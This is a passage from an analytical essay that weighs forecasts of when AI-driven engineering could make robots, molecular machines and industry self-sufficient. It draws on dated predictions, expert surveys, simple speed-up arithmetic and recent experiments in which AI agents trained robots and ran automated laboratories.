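3. Tools that can be used again. One tool picks up fresh material, delivers it and repeats the cycle thousands of times. At present every pair of carbon atoms uses up a molecule that chemists had to make.
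4. Moving parts. A bearing built in this way turns for billions of cycles at a useful speed, and somebody measures the heat it produces. Drexler and Jones would then have a number to argue about. A test at room temperature would be much more informative than one at 4 kelvin.
5. A built machine that builds. A probe makes a small arm, and the arm does mechanosynthesis, even if its power and instructions come from outside.
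6. A copy that can copy. The arm makes a second arm from simple molecules, and the second makes a third. This is NASA's Fertility Test at the molecular scale.
7. Large numbers working together. Billions of such devices, with motors and filters that work, produce an object big enough to pick up.
8. Supplies. Machines provide the feedstock, electrical power and cooling that the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle founded, says its proposed factory would need. They also make the computers that control the work.

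CBN's experiments are partway through step 1. The steps may not take equal time. Once an arm could copy itself, for example, making billions might be quick. But step 5 looks like the largest jump, because it requires going from structures with tens of atoms to a working machine with thousands or millions.

The biological route starts instead with cells that already copy themselves. It still lacks a designed protein tool that builds with something much stiffer than protein, then tools made of that stiffer material that work outside water, and finally a part that a computer or power station could use. An enzyme that added even one carbon atom to a diamond surface would answer the strongest chemical objection to the route Yudkowsky suggests, and would begin to answer Jones's doubt that anyone can get from soft machines to hard ones.

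## Whether past delays are a guide once AI does the engineering

Cotra and Lee disagree about dates partly because they extrapolate from different histories. Lee looks at delivery robots and driverless taxis, and Brooks looks at a longer list of technologies, most of which took decades to spread. Cotra looks at AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks, and they can now complete some that take human experts hours or days.

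But people did the engineering in all of Brooks's examples, and recent AI progress has mostly been in work done on a computer. Neither record includes AI systems that design, test and build physical machines, so both sides have to guess how far their evidence applies.

### How dated forecasts have turned out

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. Several that proved too optimistic are about physical work. He thought 2025 was the earliest that anybody might demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van through a customer's front door, and 2028 the earliest that anybody might deploy one. By January 2026 he had seen no demonstration and no longer expected deployment this decade. He had also hoped that dexterous robot hands would be generally available between 2030 and 2040, but he now expects the hands in real use to remain poor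 beyond 2036, which leaves only the last few years of that range.

His record on software is different. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and said that somebody had already published the idea behind it. Large language models fit that description well, but he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

Brooks often predicted only that something wouldn't happen before a given year. Such predictions come true if nothing happens, so slow progress in a field makes the forecaster look accurate. They were still a real test, because companies were promising several breakthroughs, any one of which could have proved him wrong. He also has a score called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived but rely on people the companies don't mention. Anyone scoring Cotra's forecast will probably need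 a similar score.

At the end of 2017, when Bitcoin was trading at around $13,000, Brooks almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He says he nearly got this wrong, but left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject and the market made no sense to him. He now tells himself to predict only in fields he knows. That rule is sensible, but it limits how much we can learn from his record on robots, because if AI systems take over the engineering, progress will depend on a process that nobody has experience of.

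Some of what he wrote in January 2026 is already out of date, though his complaints about hands are less dated. He wrote that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes instead of hours and that the robots couldn't recharge themselves. But the humanoids that sorted parcels for 200 hours walked to their own chargers, and Unitree now has one that it says runs for about eight hours on a charge, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before*.

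Musk's forecasts for Optimus have erred much further on the optimistic side.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production of the first version in 2023 | Tesla started its high-volume line in October 2026 |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | No sales by late 2026 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025 | A few hundred |
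| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | – |

In April 2024, Tesla's first sales of its robots to outside customers were supposedly 20 months away. In October 2026 they were supposedly 14 months away, so the target had come only six months closer in two and a half years. If it kept slipping at that rate, those sales would begin in about 2032. Two dates are far too few for a forecast, and Tesla now has a production line, which it didn't have in 2024. But the calculation shows that a target can get closer even if it is repeatedly postponed.

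Other robot companies make similar promises. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière think humanoid production might reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, but only if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

Forecasts about molecular machines have done even worse. In 1995, Drexler guessed in Wired magazine that the first molecular assembler would arrive in 2015. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, later called molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2020 to 2025. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029.

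Kurzweil's two dates are a useful comparison because he reached both by extrapolating exponential trends. The nanotechnology date has passed and nobody has built a working fabricator. His date for AI seemed absurdly early to many researchers in 2005, but by 2025 it was the same as Kokotajlo's median for AGI. The difference may be due to funding as well as physical difficulty. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while hardly anybody paid for work on assemblers.

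### Where forecasters expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, has found that people tend to underestimate progress in AI software. In a tournament it held in 2022, the typical AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

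The institute now surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

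AI may be able to take over engineering work sooner than most experts expect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. These extrapolations are about research on AI itself, where the experiments run on computers, so they don't show how long it would take to develop a durable robot hand.

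AI researchers were too optimistic about at least one physical task. In a 2016 survey, their typical forecast was that a machine would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker by about 2022. In 2026, Figure's humanoids folded towels successfully in 62% of trials. One task can't establish a pattern, but this result fits Brooks's experience and Musk's. A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI software should probably expect AI to start doing the engineering earlier, but those underestimates aren't a good reason to expect the engineering itself to take less time.

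### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey the date was 2061, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in the eight years between the two surveys.

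When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave a much later date, with a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automatable by 2098. The two sets of answers are inconsistent if they describe the same future, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The survey team doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart. That gap is bigger than the 40 years between 2036, the year by which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not, and Lee's median of 2076, and either of them could cite the survey in support.

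The order of the questions may be part of the explanation. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about a hard case may lead people to give later dates, and it may also make their answers more realistic, since self-sufficient AI depends on those last jobs.

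Neither question is about self-sufficient AI. Both are stricter in one way, because machines must beat people on quality and cost, whereas a self-sufficient industry could be slow and wasteful. They are looser in another, because AI Impacts tells respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a mining robot that somebody could build would count even if people still worked in every mine.

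The sample has limits too. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and its analysis included 1,580 respondents. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the robot trials described earlier had produced results.

Forecasts from the robot industry cover narrower events. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, thinks humanoids could tidy a room on request in 2027 but considers 2028 more realistic, according to Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện*. His forecast depends on matching an AI model's inputs and outputs to those of a real robot, which he calls the biggest remaining problem. The founder of X Square Robot, another Chinese company, expects robotics to have its equivalent of the GPT breakthrough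 within about a year, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*.

| Who | The event | Date | Why people might still be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Nobody has to have built or installed the machines |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 | Nobody has to have built or installed the machines |
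| Denain and Rivière | Robots can do most manual tasks | End of 2027, assumed for a calculation | Some manual tasks remain |
| Unitree's founder | Humanoids tidy a room on request | 2027 or, more realistically, 2028 | It is one household chore |
| X Square Robot's founder | A GPT-like breakthrough for robots | Within about a year | A breakthrough in AI needn't produce durable machines |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | People could still build and repair the robots |

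Denain and Rivière also released forecasting questions about robotics with Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions. Even if robots can do "most manual tasks" by the date they assumed, self-sufficient AI could still be a long way off, because "most" could mean 60% or 95%, and Lee's argument is about the remaining tasks.

### If thinking took no time

Suppose developing a new robot hand takes five years, and 40% of that time is spent on physical tests that nobody can speed up. The other 60% is thinking, which includes design, programming and interpreting the test results. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the tests would still take two years, so the project would go 5/2 = 2.5 times as fast.

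More generally, if tests take a share f of the time and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of time spent on tests | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When tests take 40% of a project's time, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as people would finish only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times as fast. The 10,000-fold speed that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would therefore matter much less if they were wrong about testing.

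The same arithmetic shows roughly how AI engineers would change Lee's forecast. If they took over in 2031 and work went 2.5 times as fast, the 45 years left until his median date of 2076 would shrink to 18. Self-sufficient AI would then arrive in 2049, still 13 years after Cotra's date. The calculation is crude because Lee presumably already allows for some help from AI.

People who expect faster progress can reply that the 40% isn't fixed, because better simulation could replace many physical tests. If it replaced three-quarters of them, the two years of testing would fall to six months and the whole project would go ten times as fast. Simulation works best where engineers already understand the physics, as with the stresses in a metal bracket. It works less well for friction, wear and soft objects, which cause much of the difficulty with hands. Somebody also still has to check the simulation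 against real measurements.

Parallel testing would help when tests don't depend on each other's results. A company with plenty of money and robots could try a hundred finger designs at once. Endurance is harder to test this way. Running 1,000 gearboxes for 20 hours each produces 20,000 hours of data, but no data on faults that appear only after 20 hours. Finding out directly whether a gearbox lasts 20,000 hours takes 2.3 years, however many the company runs. Engineers often speed up such tests with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but this is reliable only if they know how the part normally fails.

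A very capable AI might also learn more from each test, because it could choose better experiments and notice more in the results. In a discussion of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, a commenter suggested that a superintelligence would therefore need fewer doublings of production to halve costs, which would make the experience curve steeper. Davidson disagreed, arguing that if the AI learned ten times as much from each robot, making a million robots would teach it as much as making ten million teaches people. Costs would fall suddenly when the AI took over, but each later halving would need as many doublings as before.

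The difference between the two positions grows over time. Suppose costs halve with every three doublings of production. Learning ten times as much would multiply costs by 10^(−1/3), or about 0.46, but only once. After ten doublings, costs would fall to 10% of their original level with people in charge and to just under 5% with Davidson's one-time gain. If AI instead halved costs every 1.5 doublings, they would fall to 1%.

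The commenter answered with a thought experiment in which ten-year-olds run a robot factory. They seem unlikely to match Tesla's costs just by making ten times as many robots. Davidson thought that they might stop improving at some point, and that people might likewise reach a limit that a superintelligence wouldn't. The commenter also pointed out that modern engineers can build a strong rope bridge at the first attempt, whereas earlier societies might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that a superintelligence might invent new ways of learning, as people once invented the scientific method, and might eventually learn 10,000 times as much as people do. If that happened gradually, it could look like a steeper curve.

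Davidson's point about the shape of the curve seems roughly right, but the size of the gain matters at least as much. With the same experience curve, a one-time 10,000-fold gain would cut costs by 95%. Nobody has good evidence about whether the gain would be closer to tenfold or 10,000-fold.

Development is only one source of delay. Faster engineering alone wouldn't have made Microsoft adopt Linux sooner, or persuaded restaurants and local authorities to accept Starship's robots. AI engineers could make robots cheaper and more reliable, which would give buyers and regulators fewer reasons to wait, but people would still decide at their own pace. Brooks's long deployment times therefore remain a reasonable guide as long as people decide what to buy and allow. They would be a much poorer guide if AI systems, or a few companies that relied on them, could order new factories without persuading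 many other people.

### Robots that AI systems train

AI systems have started to do some robotics research. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents taught real robots skills such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting pins into four-millimetre holes and cutting a cable tie.

In the first stage of the work, people gave the agents a few minutes of examples of success and failure, and the agents wrote software to judge each attempt and put the objects back afterwards. People gave feedback until this software worked well. In the second stage, the agents worked on their own, reading research papers, changing the robot's training code, running the robot, studying the recordings and trying again. The robots eventually succeeded 99% of the time at the hardest tasks, although a run counted as a success if the robot got it right within eight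 retries.

The experiment provides some evidence on each of the three replies about testing, and its evidence on simulation is discouraging. All three AI agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned to push the block in a simulator, but two failed with the real robot because friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. The third agent's success showed that the task was possible, but success in the simulator didn't predict which agent would succeed with the real robot.

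Testing with eight robots in parallel made the work only roughly 2.5 times as fast as with one. Learning to push the block took about five hours with one robot and about two with eight. The time for fitting pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The formula above, with s = 8, gives a speedup of about 2.5 if a little under a third of the work couldn't be shared.

The agents also wrote notes on what had worked in the pin task, and other agents used the notes to learn to fit a graphics processor into a socket. This is a modest example of learning more per test, because the new task could start from the old results.

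The AI agents' thinking time often limited the speed of the work. The robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. Each robot worked a smaller share of the time as the fleet grew, because the agents spent more time reading about one another's results. The amount of AI processing also grew faster than the number of robots. A faster AI would therefore have saved a lot of time in this laboratory, unlike in the example of the robot hand. But a pin takes seconds to insert, and the robot can clear up after itself. The agents were also only improving software for existing arms, and were not asked to design a better gripper or find out how long one lasts.

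### Unitree's plan to automate its engineers' work

Unitree wants to do something similar on a much larger scale. In October 2026 it announced Unitree Rehearsal, which aims to make robots that improve without any input from human engineers, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes a loop in which AI agents look for research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The company then checks the best results for use on real robots, and a separate system scores them before the next round. People help with the scoring when necessary, so the company hasn't yet removed its engineers from the loop.

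Wang told a forum in Shanghai in November that automated self-improvement had been slower in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models, which can collect data, train and measure their own progress with less human help. He also said his company could easily afford to use 10,000 robots for testing. If each attempted one grasp a minute, they would make more than 14 million attempts a day. That would produce a huge amount of data, provided the robots could reset their own experiments and the AI could process the results as fast as they arrived.

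Unitree's evidence so far is mostly demonstrations. Its videos show humanoids using GPT-6 to paint pictures, change their brush water and mix colours, all without special training. According to Dir.bg, the company didn't repeat this live on stage. Xataka notes that Unitree still has to prove that the method is efficient and the skills carry over to the real world. Wang himself says that models plan and navigate well but make mistakes when they handle objects. He calls this remaining problem the "last millimetre" and expects the industry to solve it in one or two years.

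Wang Dong, a co-founder of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, was less optimistic at the same event. He said AI for robots was still behind expectations because hardware was expensive and real data was scarce. His company would presumably sell more chips if robots became widespread, so he has no obvious commercial reason to understate their progress. An automated loop might ease the data shortage, but it would help less with the cost of hardware.

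### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories are another way to see how far AI can speed up physical research. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, which makes proteins outside living cells. In six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell by about 40%. Testing thousands of mixtures at once removed most of the waiting. But the AI needed the results of each round to plan the next, so it still had to wait for six rounds of chemistry in sequence.

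The laboratory could work this way because every experiment used small amounts of liquid in standard plates, which robots handle easily. Developing a gearbox or a mining machine involves parts of many shapes, suppliers who deliver late and tests that can destroy the prototype.

It can also be hard to tell how much an AI contributed. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the AI's contribution followed years of human laboratory work, and the announcement is poor evidence that AI can do such work quickly. Claude may still have found something the group had missed. Measuring a speed-up would require knowing how long the same step would have taken without the AI,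 and nobody has published that comparison.

Companies that build robots could produce better evidence from their own records. Tesla, for example, has redesigned the Optimus hand several times. If it recorded how many months each version spent in design, testing and waiting for parts, it could see which stages AI was shortening. If only design time fell, that would suggest that the 2.5-fold limit, or something like it, holds. If testing time also fell, and the new hands lasted at least as long as the old ones, past delays would be a much weaker guide to future ones.
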